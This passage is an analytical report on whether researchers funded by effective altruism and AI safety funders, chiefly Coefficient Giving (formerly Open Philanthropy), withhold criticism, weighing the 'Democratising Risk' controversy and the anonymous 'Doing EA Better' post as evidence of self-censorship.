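# Testimony of self-censorship among grantees in effective altruism and AI safety

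## Funding in AI safety and what counts as a report of self-censorship

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members donate to and work on global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause. Many early AI safety organizations and several of their funders came out of the movement. Since 2021, researchers and staff in both fields have said, some of them anonymously, that they or their colleagues withheld criticism of major funders for fear of losing support. Judging these statements requires knowing who funds whom and what such testimony can prove.

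The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage at this point", but also that Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Someone in the movement who criticizes Coefficient may therefore be criticizing the funder of their own salary or of the conference they attend.

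### How a grant reaches a researcher

A Coefficient grantmaker described three routes to funding in a May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Some people submit proposals, often in response to a published call. Coefficient also renews grants to existing grantees and encourages the best performers to grow. Sometimes its staff decide an organization should exist, look for a founder and help that person start it. Coefficient has been shifting its effort toward recruiting founders in this way.

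Whatever the route, a grantmaker then investigates. Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), which profiles three grantmakers, describes calls with the applicant, short conversations with outside experts, reference checks and a written case for the people who decide. One biosecurity grant in those profiles began without an application. The grantmaker asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event, and after one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several months of full support for a master's graduate. Decisions can be quick. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator.

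Funders give money to organizations that pay staff, directly to individuals, or through intermediaries. For example, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that in September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organization it also funds. So a researcher can depend on Coefficient's money without ever dealing with Coefficient.

Moving fast makes sense if, as Coefficient's staff think, there may be only a few years left to prepare for transformative AI. But it also makes funding depend heavily on private opinions. Someone whose name doesn't come up when a grantmaker asks around gets no rejection letter. These opinions also spread. Trevor Levin, who funds AI policy work, describes a day on which he gave his opinion of proposals, answered requests for job referrals and talked to an outside funder about investigating something together.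 None of this is evidence that any grantmaker holds a grudge, but it does explain how a grantee could worry about one and never find out whether it exists.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, which runs a platform for public grant proposals, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. These are the larger entries as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
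|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds, long funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
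| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled rounds with part-time evaluators | $0 | $45M |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 72% of the total across the full list in 2025 and a little over half of what funders expect to give in 2026. Both percentages are calculated from rough figures.

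The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, which show $324 million in 189 grants from Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million in 43 grants from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, more than the public list shows for the whole AI fund. Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024.

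The "$1 billion" figure for 2026 has also covered different things. In a spring hiring notice from Coefficient Giving, it covered both AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. The May post on grantmakers gave about the same sum for AI alone. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counted biosecurity separately. The broad picture is the same under any of these definitions.

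Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants, but judges that this does not change the big picture much. Such overlap matters more for the question of independence. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. A grantee who falls out with Coefficient and applies to SFF or Lightcone Commons will have different evaluators, but some of the money will still come from Moskovitz.

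Other funders are growing. Longview and Macroscopic each expect to give more than three times what they gave in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation would go from giving nothing to being the second-largest funder. Some of these projections are uncertain. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also reported that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

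Grantees care about whether anyone else would fund them, and market share is only a proxy for that. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that if a grantee's main funder withdrew, often no other funder could take over as its majority funder. Lewars runs a donor advisory and a small fund, and he declares the conflict of interest. He also writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. That fits the 2025 figures for every funder except Longview, which gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient, but it fits the 2026 expectations less well.

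Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the organization took that name, acknowledges that Coefficient and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks other donors to correct the two organizations' blind spots. It adds that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Good Ventures also declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff think is outstanding, and it further narrowed the range of work it funds in 2024.

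### Where people say these things

Much of the testimony appeared on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism, itself a Coefficient grantee, runs the EA Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, runs LessWrong, an older site for people interested in reasoning and AI. Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the score affects how many people see them. They can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Anyone can open an account under an invented name. A high score shows that the readers who voted liked a post, but not that it is true or that its author's experience is common.

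Funders read these sites and argue on them. Under the May post about grantmakers, a commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF complained that such appeals draw thousands of people into unsuccessful applications, and the grantmaker replied at length. Another commenter called Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". So some people do criticize the largest funder openly. It is harder to say how much more criticism there would be if nobody were afraid, because the comments come only from people who were willing to post them.

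### Self-censorship, chilling effects and retaliation

Self-censorship means withholding one's view because one expects a penalty for stating it. A researcher self-censors if she writes a post arguing that her funder's favorite research program has failed, then deletes it because she remembers that her grant is up for renewal in March. Deleting the post because she came to doubt the argument or had no time to finish it would be ordinary editing.

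A chilling effect occurs when members of a group withhold criticism because they expect to be penalized for it, whether or not anyone ever is. For example, staff at eight organizations might each notice the same flaw in a funder's strategy but not mention it because they expect trouble. The funder, who has punished no one and might have welcomed the criticism, then takes their silence for agreement.

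Retaliation is an actual penalty for criticism, such as a refused grant, a lost job or exclusion from an event. For example, a program officer who was about to renew a grant might refuse because they read a critical post by the grantee.

Retaliation is hard to establish because it requires showing that criticism caused the funder's decision, and funders often reject proposals for other reasons. Coefficient Giving expects "to keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", and a grantmaker's May post lists several mundane reasons why a strong organization might still be short of money, such as being in a queue that staff had no time to reach. A critic whose renewal stalls has reason to wonder why, but usually cannot find out.

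In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew its grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth. SFF's explanation, as quoted by Manifund, was that it found public statements of his "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This counts as retaliation in the sense used here only if he was criticizing a funder, which is unclear from the quoted explanation. Either way, other grantees may become more cautious about what they say in public.

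### Who is speaking, and about whom

In a first-hand report, someone describes what they themselves withheld or experienced, as in "I cut the section on our funder." In a second-hand report, someone passes on what other people said they withheld or feared, as in "Several colleagues told me they would never publish that." The colleagues may have been exaggerating, or the speaker may have misunderstood them. Two speakers may also be describing the same colleague, who could then be counted twice.

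Lewars's account is a borderline case. He writes that he has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand testimony that organizations consider the funder's reaction, but not that anyone withheld a criticism, since an organization planning next year's budget would ask the same question.

Sources also differ in how far they identify themselves. Named sources stake their reputations on their claims, and readers can check where they worked and who paid them. But people who feel safe enough to sign their names may differ from those who are most afraid. A pseudonymous account, which someone keeps over time under an invented name, has a record of earlier posts that readers can judge, though they still cannot check the author's job. A burner account has neither a name nor a history, because someone opened it for one or a few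 posts. Its author might be a grantee with a lot to lose or someone with a grudge who never held a grant, and one person could run several. Reports from burner accounts should not be dismissed, because a frightened grantee would have good reason to use one, but they need outside support, such as details that a third party can confirm.

Whether a report is anonymous is independent of whether it is first-hand. Someone can use a burner account to admit to self-censorship, and a well-known researcher can sign a post that contains only hearsay.

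### Five claims that a report may support

People cite the same testimony for quite different conclusions. There are at least five:

1. Some people hold back criticism.
2. Many people do.
3. They hold back because of funders, and not for some other reason.
4. Their fear is justified.
5. What they withheld mattered.

One credible first-hand report is enough to establish claim 1, but it provides almost no support for claim 2, which is about a proportion. Coefficient lists 232 AI grants for 2025, many of them to organizations with dozens of staff, and BlueDot had made 1,276 mostly small grants by November 2026. The number of people whose income comes partly from these grants is probably in the thousands. Twenty testimonies would be consistent with a problem that affects 1% of these people or most of them, and only a survey with a decent sample could show which.

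Even a survey showing that half the field holds back would not settle claim 3. People stay quiet because they fear their boss or downvotes, or because they hope to work at an AI company, and some think that airing a criticism would hurt a cause they believe in. Evidence that funders cause the silence would be people naming a funder as the reason without prompting, or people who depend on a funder holding back more than comparable people who do not.

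Claim 4 is about how funders behave, and whether grantees' fear is sincere has little bearing on it. A grantee can sincerely fear a program officer who would have welcomed her criticism. Testing the claim requires comparing what happened to people who spoke up with what happened to similar people who kept quiet. That comparison is difficult for the reasons given above, and also because critics who expected the worst consequences never spoke up. The absence of any proven case of retaliation is therefore weaker evidence that funders don't retaliate than it appears.

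Claim 5 depends on what was withheld. A person's fear might be justified even if they held back only a complaint about an application form, or an objection the funder had already heard many times. Claim 5 does not depend on claim 4, though, because a mistaken fear can keep a good argument out of a billion-dollar decision just as a correct one can. Testimony helps least with claim 5, since people who report having held something back have usually not gone on to publish it.

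## The authors of "Democratising Risk" (2021)

At the end of December 2021, two early-career researchers released, under their own names, a paper criticizing their field and an account of how colleagues had tried to stop them. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Luke Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The German magazine *Stern* had profiled Cremer in 2017 as a 22-year-old convert to effective altruism, according to *The good delusion* (2022). Kemp got involved in the movement in Australia the same year, as he told Jones and Klemperer (2022) in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*.

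### What the paper argued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of an existential risk covers both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of such risks relies on a single "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism (the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome contains the most well-being overall) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now).

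They thought this was too narrow a basis for a subject that concerns everyone. They pointed out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, as well as one wiped out by nuclear war. They doubted that many people would accept this. In one survey they cited, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while one of the few papers offering a different framework had 24.

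The paper also warned that the approach could lead to dangerous policies. Its examples include an essay in which Bostrom discusses extreme surveillance as protection against destructive technologies, and a book by the philosopher Toby Ord that recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping AI. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to keep the study of how humanity might die out separate from the question of which futures are good. They also wanted the wider public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

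Bostrom directed FHI, so Cremer was criticizing the head of her own institute. She and Kemp also wrote that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", citing Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as an example. Colleagues who were nervous about the paper could therefore have been worried about a boss, a funder or both.

### What the authors said happened

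In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) announced the paper on the EA Forum and gave both authors' account of writing it. The paper was on its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to be skeptical. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others accused the pair of lacking rigor and having bad intentions. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper either of them had written, and said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes about whether to publish it, how funders might react and whether the people they criticized would be upset.

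Cremer wrote that some reviewers told the authors that the field was already intellectually diverse and had no dominant techno-utopian approach. The same people then tried to prevent publication, she wrote, largely because they feared offending funders who sympathized with that approach. They were often senior scholars, and they said in private that any criticism of central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

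The post mixes what happened to the authors with what other people told them:

| Statement in the post | Kind of report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors | First-hand | No other party to these disputes is named |
| They considered publishing anonymously, but signed | First-hand | None for the signing, since their names are on the paper |
| Some reviewers accused them of bad intentions | First-hand | The reviewers' words are not quoted |
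| Some reviewers tried to prevent publication | First-hand about the pressure, second-hand about the motive | The post does not say what the reviewers did |
| Senior scholars feared losing EA funding | Second-hand | The scholars are unnamed and uncounted |
| Readers were grateful but would not dare to write such a paper | Second-hand | The readers' reasons are missing |
| Readers who agreed asked the authors not to repeat their names | Second-hand | The readers' reasons are missing |

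Cremer and Kemp ultimately published their criticism under their own names, so the evidence of self-censorship concerns other people.

The readers who thanked Cremer and Kemp privately are the clearest case. Some had reached the same conclusions independently but did not want their names connected with them, which is close to the definition of self-censorship. Cremer does not say what these readers feared. It may have been the reaction of Open Philanthropy, a supervisor or their friends.

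The senior scholars were trying to get someone else to hold back. They gave funding as their reason, at least by Cremer's account, but they also disputed the paper's central claim. Nothing in the post suggests that they were withholding a similar criticism of their own. Pressuring others may do more harm than self-censorship, because a junior researcher who needs references and a next job has good reason to listen to a senior one.

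Cremer later said that she and Kemp had kept the scholars anonymous to protect their privacy, and because she found the role of the community more interesting than who had said what. Because the scholars were anonymous, nobody else could ask them whether she had understood them correctly.

### How funders and movement leaders replied

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was among those who replied quickly. He wrote that he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper. He apologized that people had discouraged the authors from publishing and that they'd had to worry about funding. He also said he was excited to fund or otherwise encourage "red team" work on EA and longtermism, meaning criticism that deliberately looks for weaknesses. He invited readers to email him suggestions and promised to try to consider them by the end of January.

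A grantmaker whom others in the thread addressed as Nick wrote that the paper would not count as a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. He said this publicly in the hope that other critics would worry less. The next commenter agreed and added that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular EA ideas.

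These public commitments have some value, because the people who made them control money and would have looked bad if they had later refused to fund Cremer or Kemp. But Nick could only promise for his own decisions. The promises also came after publication, so they are weak evidence of what a senior scholar could reasonably have believed during the months of drafting.

### Could Open Philanthropy have hurt the authors?

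The most detailed challenge to the scholars' fears came from a commenter who disclosed that they had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and were due to start at Open Philanthropy on January 3. The commenter searched Open Philanthropy's grants database and found no grants to CSER, Kemp's institute. They argued that the fears were unwarranted because a funder cannot cut money it does not give.

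This argument doesn't apply to Cremer, whose institute, FHI, had funding to lose. In a footnote on who funds the field, she and Kemp put Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $14 million.

The commenter knew that Open Philanthropy funded FHI, but separately argued that it seemed "inconceivable" that a single paper would end this funding, because FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of new grants. This judgment about how Open Philanthropy's staff behave came from someone who had attended two gatherings of EA leaders and heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, and it could well be right. But readers had to take it on trust, whereas they could look up the absence of grants to CSER themselves.

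The argument is weaker than it looks even for CSER. According to Cremer, the scholars feared being unable to *secure* funding from EA sources in general, with Open Philanthropy as an example. A funder that gives an institute nothing can still refuse its next application. The paper's footnote names Jaan Tallinn, the longtime funder of SFF, as one of CSER's co-founders, so CSER had ties to the field's donors even without a grant from Open Philanthropy.

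The commenter also argued that Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of AI organizations with perhaps hundreds of scholars, and that surely some of them had already written things that went against its agenda. This is plausible, though the comment gives no examples. The commenter added that stories of this kind always seem to end in vague accusations without names or documents, and that a long search for a "smoking gun" had found nothing. That frustration is understandable, but the missing names don't help much in deciding who is right, because frightened people would ask for anonymity whether or not anyone was going to punish them.

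Cremer replied that she hadn't seen enough evidence to justify the scholars' reaction either. She and Kemp had asked them why they expected Open Philanthropy to punish critical papers and found the answers unconvincing, and her own dealings with people there suggested the opposite. Her concern was instead that some EAs with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs believed Open Philanthropy would retaliate, and acted on that belief.

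Cremer, who made the accusation public and had questioned the frightened scholars directly, thought their fear was probably mistaken but did harm anyway. An anonymous group of critics later presented the case as proof of a chilling effect. If her account is accurate, there was one, but the case provides almost no evidence that Open Philanthropy punished anyone.

### Was the paper just not very good?

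Reviewers might also have been hostile because they thought the paper was bad. In one of the most upvoted replies, a user called Rubi said it was poorly argued because it took on too much at once, often asserting objections without supporting them and ignoring obvious responses. For example, "Democratising Risk" called it unclear why speeding up some technologies and slowing others would work better than outright bans, but did not go through the arguments for that approach. Rubi thought this style was the main cause of the "blowback". Another commenter agreed that the paper was too wide-ranging, and a third considered its treatment of Bostrom's surveillance essay very uncharitable.

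Cremer replied that the paper was meant to set out unanswered questions, much like a research agenda, and that nobody expected other work in the field to answer every possible counterargument. She noted that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed an earlier draft, had also called the paper polemical and advised concentrating on one section, but she disagreed with him.

In her post, Cremer argued that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. She later added that the only people who called the paper unrigorous were EAs whom it had upset. But strongly committed EAs would also be more likely to hold the views the paper criticized and to know the standard replies. The authors had also picked half the reviewers because they expected them to be skeptical. One would therefore expect reviewers who identified more strongly with EA to be more hostile, even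 if every reviewer had judged the paper honestly.

A weak paper could explain the harsh reviews and the advice not to publish, but not why scholars brought up Open Philanthropy. Funding may have been an excuse. A pseudonymous commenter imagined a research director who thinks a new employee's work is poor, can't bring herself to say so, and blames the funders instead. The commenter believed that something like this had happened but offered no evidence, and another user called the comment a veiled attack on Cremer. Still, people sometimes give a polite reason instead of the real one, and Cremer could only report the reason she was given.

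It's also possible both that the paper had serious flaws and that some scholars were afraid of funders. Several commenters who disagreed with much of the paper were dismayed that anyone had discouraged its publication. One wrote that the paper was well within the range of normal academic dissent.

The discussion of quality raised another difficulty in recognizing retaliation. Rubi argued that a researcher who consistently makes bad arguments should eventually lose funding, and later clarified that this paper came nowhere near that point. Others replied that funders find it hard to separate their judgment of research quality from disagreement with its conclusions. A grantmaker could turn down a critic's next proposal, sincerely believing that the critic does poor work, and the critic would experience this as punishment. Some commenters thought that having more funders would help, since a rejection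 from one would then matter less.

One anonymous user in the thread, who criticized Rubi, described their own fear of funders, saying that open dissent would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant from an EA organization. The same user found it suspicious that Rubi would defend the establishment from what looked like a throwaway account, and brought up Ó hÉigeartaigh's name. Ó hÉigeartaigh denied being Rubi and asked the moderators to check. Rubi turned out to be using a real-life nickname. The anonymous user's fear may have been sincere, but nobody could check whether they had ever applied for an EA job or grant.

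### What the authors have said since

Readers later learned that Émile P. Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, had been involved in the project. This raised the possibility that reviewers had reacted to Torres rather than to the arguments. Posting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer replied that the reviewers she had described had not known of Torres's involvement. She had joined in December 2020, when Kemp and Torres had a very early draft, and thought its tone and content needed major rewriting. She and Kemp stopped working with Torres because the three wanted different things and because Torres had already published much of the draft separately. She did not recall anyone forcing them to drop Torres.

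She did say that the paper's likely reception was one factor in that decision, because many EAs discounted anything with Torres's name on it. She and Kemp also worked hard to adjust the tone for EA readers. This is first-hand testimony that they changed how they presented their criticism because of how the audience might react. But they aimed to get the arguments a fair hearing, and she does not mention funders as a reason.

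In the same comment, Cremer said it had not felt good to hear that the paper would damage an institution, but that since publication EAs had "so far been kind towards me". She hoped her example would show others that speaking up was "not so bad", and she thought people had become more aware of the risk of self-censorship.

Cremer's later statements are more bitter, but her complaint in them is different. She made them after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for Vox, she recalled saying on a podcast the previous May that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She wrote that she had completely failed to get EAs to adopt her suggestions. By her account, they congratulated themselves on holding an essay contest for criticism and left 253 comments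 on the paper, but changed nothing that mattered.

In her original post, Cremer had suggested breaking up big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers, paying for critical work and making funding decisions more transparent. One commenter had asked how anybody could break up a private foundation. Cremer met MacAskill and sent him a longer list of ideas, followed by an email with more concrete steps. Posting as CarlaZoeC, she wrote that he told her he was busy and would forward it to his team, and that she never heard from them again. If so, the movement's leaders let her speak but did nothing in response. Other potential critics might well conclude that criticism is a waste of time, and keep quiet for that reason rather than out of fear.

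She also said she had tried and failed to persuade others to talk to journalists about EA. She guessed that they were put off by the time it took and by how little control they would have over how their quotes were used, neither of which has to do with grants.

Kemp has put more emphasis on money. He told Jones and Klemperer that he had drifted away from EA because people responded defensively to his criticisms, but was "more or less forced" to get involved again at the end of 2018. EAs were the main funders of research on catastrophic risk, and he found it almost impossible to work in the field without dealing with them. He also argued that billionaires back thinkers whose ideas suit them. He said MacAskill would not have had the same support if he had campaigned for degrowth and bans on certain technologies.

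That last claim is a counterfactual guess, and it describes selection by donors rather than self-censorship. If donors choose people who already agree with them, a field can have little criticism even though everyone in it says what they think. A survey of whether researchers hold back would not detect this, because people with other views would never have been hired.

Neither Cremer's post nor Kemp's interview describes a funder refusing or withdrawing a grant because of the paper. Cremer and Kemp continued to argue for reform together, including on a February 2023 podcast, Critiques of EA's *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp*. Kemp later wrote *Goliath's Curse*, a bestselling history of societal collapse, and the Sydney Writers' Festival page *Luke Kemp* lists him as a research affiliate at CSER. His career evidently survived the paper, but his institute, unlike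 Cremer's, had no Open Philanthropy grants to lose.

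## The anonymous group behind "Doing EA Better" (2023)

A year after Cremer and Kemp signed their paper, about ten people anonymously published a much broader critique of effective altruism. *Doing EA Better* appeared on the EA Forum in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. The post, which is more than 20,000 words long, criticizes how the movement reasons, which experts it listens to and who holds power in it. The group said that the post grew out of discussions in the summer of 2022 and that they had written most of it before the collapse. They thought the collapse had strengthened their arguments and made people more likely to listen.

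The authors called themselves committed effective altruists. Most worked on existential risk, several of them on AI. Most had insecure jobs that depended on grants, or were living on savings while they applied for funding. A couple said they were among the critics who had left EA in disappointment or been pushed out over their views, but they did not say what had happened.

Outsiders could not check any of this, or even confirm that there were ten authors. The group offered to give doubters as much detail as it could without exposing anyone, and it moved some conversations to private messages, so a few readers may have seen evidence the public has not.

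### Why they hid their names

The authors expected open criticism to endanger their careers, their access to EA spaces and their chances of "ever getting funded again". They wrote that people had several reasons for not making such criticism publicly, but that funding mattered most in the authors' experience.

Posting as ConcernedEAs, the group later said it would probably stay anonymous until it saw "costly signals" that serious public criticism would not damage a person's career, funding or social life in EA. A costly signal is an action that someone would be unlikely to take if they didn't mean it. The group proposed paying a known critic for a year to write a long critique, which, unlike a promise to welcome criticism, would cost money, and which others could easily verify.

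But the group also said that the motive for anonymity would remain as long as a small number of people with similar views made most decisions about grants and jobs, which is harder to change. A funder could pay for several hostile critiques and still leave that motive in place if the same staff chose the grantees.

Although the authors published most of their criticism, they described holding some things back. They put their concerns about racist and other reactionary ideas in EA into a footnote because they feared a full section would cause an uproar and distract from everything else. They also said that critics, themselves included, had learned to act extremely deferential or stupid, and to ask leading questions instead of stating objections. In both cases they were worried about how other EAs would react, which may or may not have been related to grants.

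### Deep and shallow critiques

The authors agreed that EAs welcomed "shallow" critiques, but thought EAs resisted "deep" ones. A shallow critique proposes a change within the accepted framework, such as rating an intervention 12% higher. It uses the movement's vocabulary and does not criticize capitalism. A deep critique suggests that EAs are getting something fundamental wrong, or challenges prominent people and their ideas. It is often political, and often sounds as if an outsider wrote it.

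The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a related complaint in his 2022 post *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, about a contest that offered prizes for criticism of EA. He praised the organizers for paying critics but objected that the contest mostly took the movement's core assumptions as given.

The group's distinction mixes what a critique claims with how it sounds, so if EAs reward a far-reaching critique, a defender of the theory can call it shallow because the author wrote like an insider. John Halstead, a researcher who posted the most detailed reply to *Doing EA Better*, offered himself as a counterexample. He and a co-author had criticized the charity evaluator GiveWell, arguing that most of the money EA had spent was used far from optimally. He said the movement had rewarded him for this.

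The authors answered that Halstead was a well-known researcher with orthodox views at a core EA organization, so readers would accept more from him. They conceded that their definition might have neglected the author's seniority. Halstead, who no longer worked at such an organization, replied with two more examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been "richly rewarded" for criticizing EA views on economic growth when he was very young. A recent post that used interest rates to question EA research on AI timelines had also been well received, and Halstead had never heard of its authors.

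These examples count against the idea that only senior people can criticize EA research. They are weaker evidence about critics with different politics or methods, since both were arguments about economics, one of the few disciplines the group thought EAs respected. A fair test would classify critiques by content before looking at how readers and funders received them.

### The argument about funding

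The group argued that it was rational for most people with serious criticisms to keep quiet. The argument has six steps, with different kinds of support:

1. EA work on existential risk depends on very few funders. The authors pointed out that almost all EA organizations had started or grown with Open Philanthropy's money, which readers could largely check against public records.
2. Funders and grantees have close ties. Some of these were also on record. For example, Luke Muehlhauser left his job as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, to join Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000. The authors accused nobody of malpractice. They also wrote that many powerful EAs were friends, housemates or romantic partners, or had been, but cited no source for this.
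3. Grantmakers judge applicants on "value alignment". The authors thought this meant accepting a package of views, including longtermism and utilitarianism, and not just wanting to do the most good. They said they had repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not aligned enough. This is first-hand testimony without names or dates.
4. Few, if any, deep critics seem to get grants. The authors presented this as an observation but gave no count.
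5. Someone who admits to unpopular views in one application may never get money from any EA funder, because word will spread. This is an inference from how closely connected the funders are.
6. Most people should therefore keep quiet, and should drop any project that a grantmaker might read as a deep critique. This is an inference from everything before it.

The group knew that prominent funders had invited applicants to share their real views. They were sure that the funders meant it, but found the invitation hard to trust, partly because they had heard of people like Cremer and Kemp facing pressure from senior colleagues. They called their evidence "contextual". None of them reported in the post that a funder had refused them a grant because of something critical they had written.

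The shortage of grants to deep critics is weaker evidence than it looks. If critics don't apply because they expect rejection, they will get few grants even from a fair funder, and the authors did not know how many had applied.

But silence can be rational even if funders are not biased. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical post will make her lose her grant, and almost no chance that it will change anything. Keeping quiet then makes sense for her, even if the true risk to her grant is zero. The authors argued in a footnote that criticism has little effect, complaining that EA leaders had called critical work like "Democratising Risk" valuable but had hardly discussed the paper's content.

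The group plausibly explained why a reasonable person might self-censor and gave some first-hand evidence that its own members were afraid, but it did not show that funders punish critics. Its argument also raises the possibility that some researchers never propose critical projects, including ones that funders would have liked. This kind of self-censorship is easy to miss when looking only at forum posts, because it leaves no deleted draft.

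### The contest entry about crypto donors

The authors' main example was "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", an entry to the 2022 contest that Mowshowitz had complained about. In it, someone using the name Sven Rone warned about relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Rone pointed out that the career advice organization 80,000 Hours had covered Bankman-Fried very favorably while he was a major donor to the movement. Rone argued that EAs had an incentive to adopt their donors' views and were failing to acknowledge it.

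According to *Doing EA Better*, Rone used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions. Rone's entry won no prize. Someone else posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers heavily downvoted it, and the commenter eventually deleted it. A few months later FTX collapsed, and the group told newcomers to the movement that Rone had been right.

The prize money came from Bankman-Fried's own philanthropy. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* (2022) names the source as the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, through which the fund let other people recommend grants. Rone was therefore seeking a prize funded by the donor whose influence the entry criticized. A later commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* wrote that the judges had rewarded long essays with incremental suggestions and ignored the one person "vaguely gesturing at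 the actual problem".

When the organizers announced the winners, one of the judges listed Rone's entry among those worth highlighting that had not won, so "ignored" is too strong. The judge disagreed with some of its claims but thought that depending on a few funding sources was an important risk. Failing to win was also normal, since 310 of the 341 entries got no prize. The judges may have underrated the entry, but there is no sign that they rejected it to protect Bankman-Fried.

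Rone was right that EAs had reason to look harder at this donor. But the entry's main argument was about incentives, and even a judge who accepted all of it would not have learned that FTX was committing fraud.

As evidence of self-censorship, the case shows one person who was frightened enough to hide their name but still spoke up. It is unclear whether Rone feared a funder, an employer or someone else. In a footnote, the authors acknowledged that they had "no idea" how much funding had mattered to Rone, and called the case an illustration and "not a pillar of our argument".

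### Does a chilling effect explain the missing examples?

Halstead asked who, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had published a major critique under a pseudonym or suffered serious personal consequences for one. The group replied that the chilling effect stopped people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to". They offered their own post as another example and said that several commenters had described keeping quiet for fear of losing access to EA funding and spaces.

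The first part of this reply holds for unpublished critiques but not for what Halstead asked about, because a chilling effect does not hide critiques published under a pseudonym or critics who spoke up and suffered for it.

It also doesn't help with a question asked a month later under *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, which the group had extracted from the post and published separately. A commenter wanted one high-quality deep critique that EAs had not considered properly. Such a critique would have to be public already. Another reader suggested Rone's entry, and a third thought it would have had more impact if Rone had said more plainly that crypto was bad.

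Even for unpublished critiques, a lack of examples is what one would see if fear had suppressed many good ones, and also what one would see if there were few to suppress. The authors' reply is only worth much if some other observation could show it to be false. There are a few candidates:

- People who stop needing EA money, because they change fields or find another funder, should start publishing criticism they had been sitting on. Some should have old drafts with dates on them. If people who leave have little new to say, fear was probably not holding much back.
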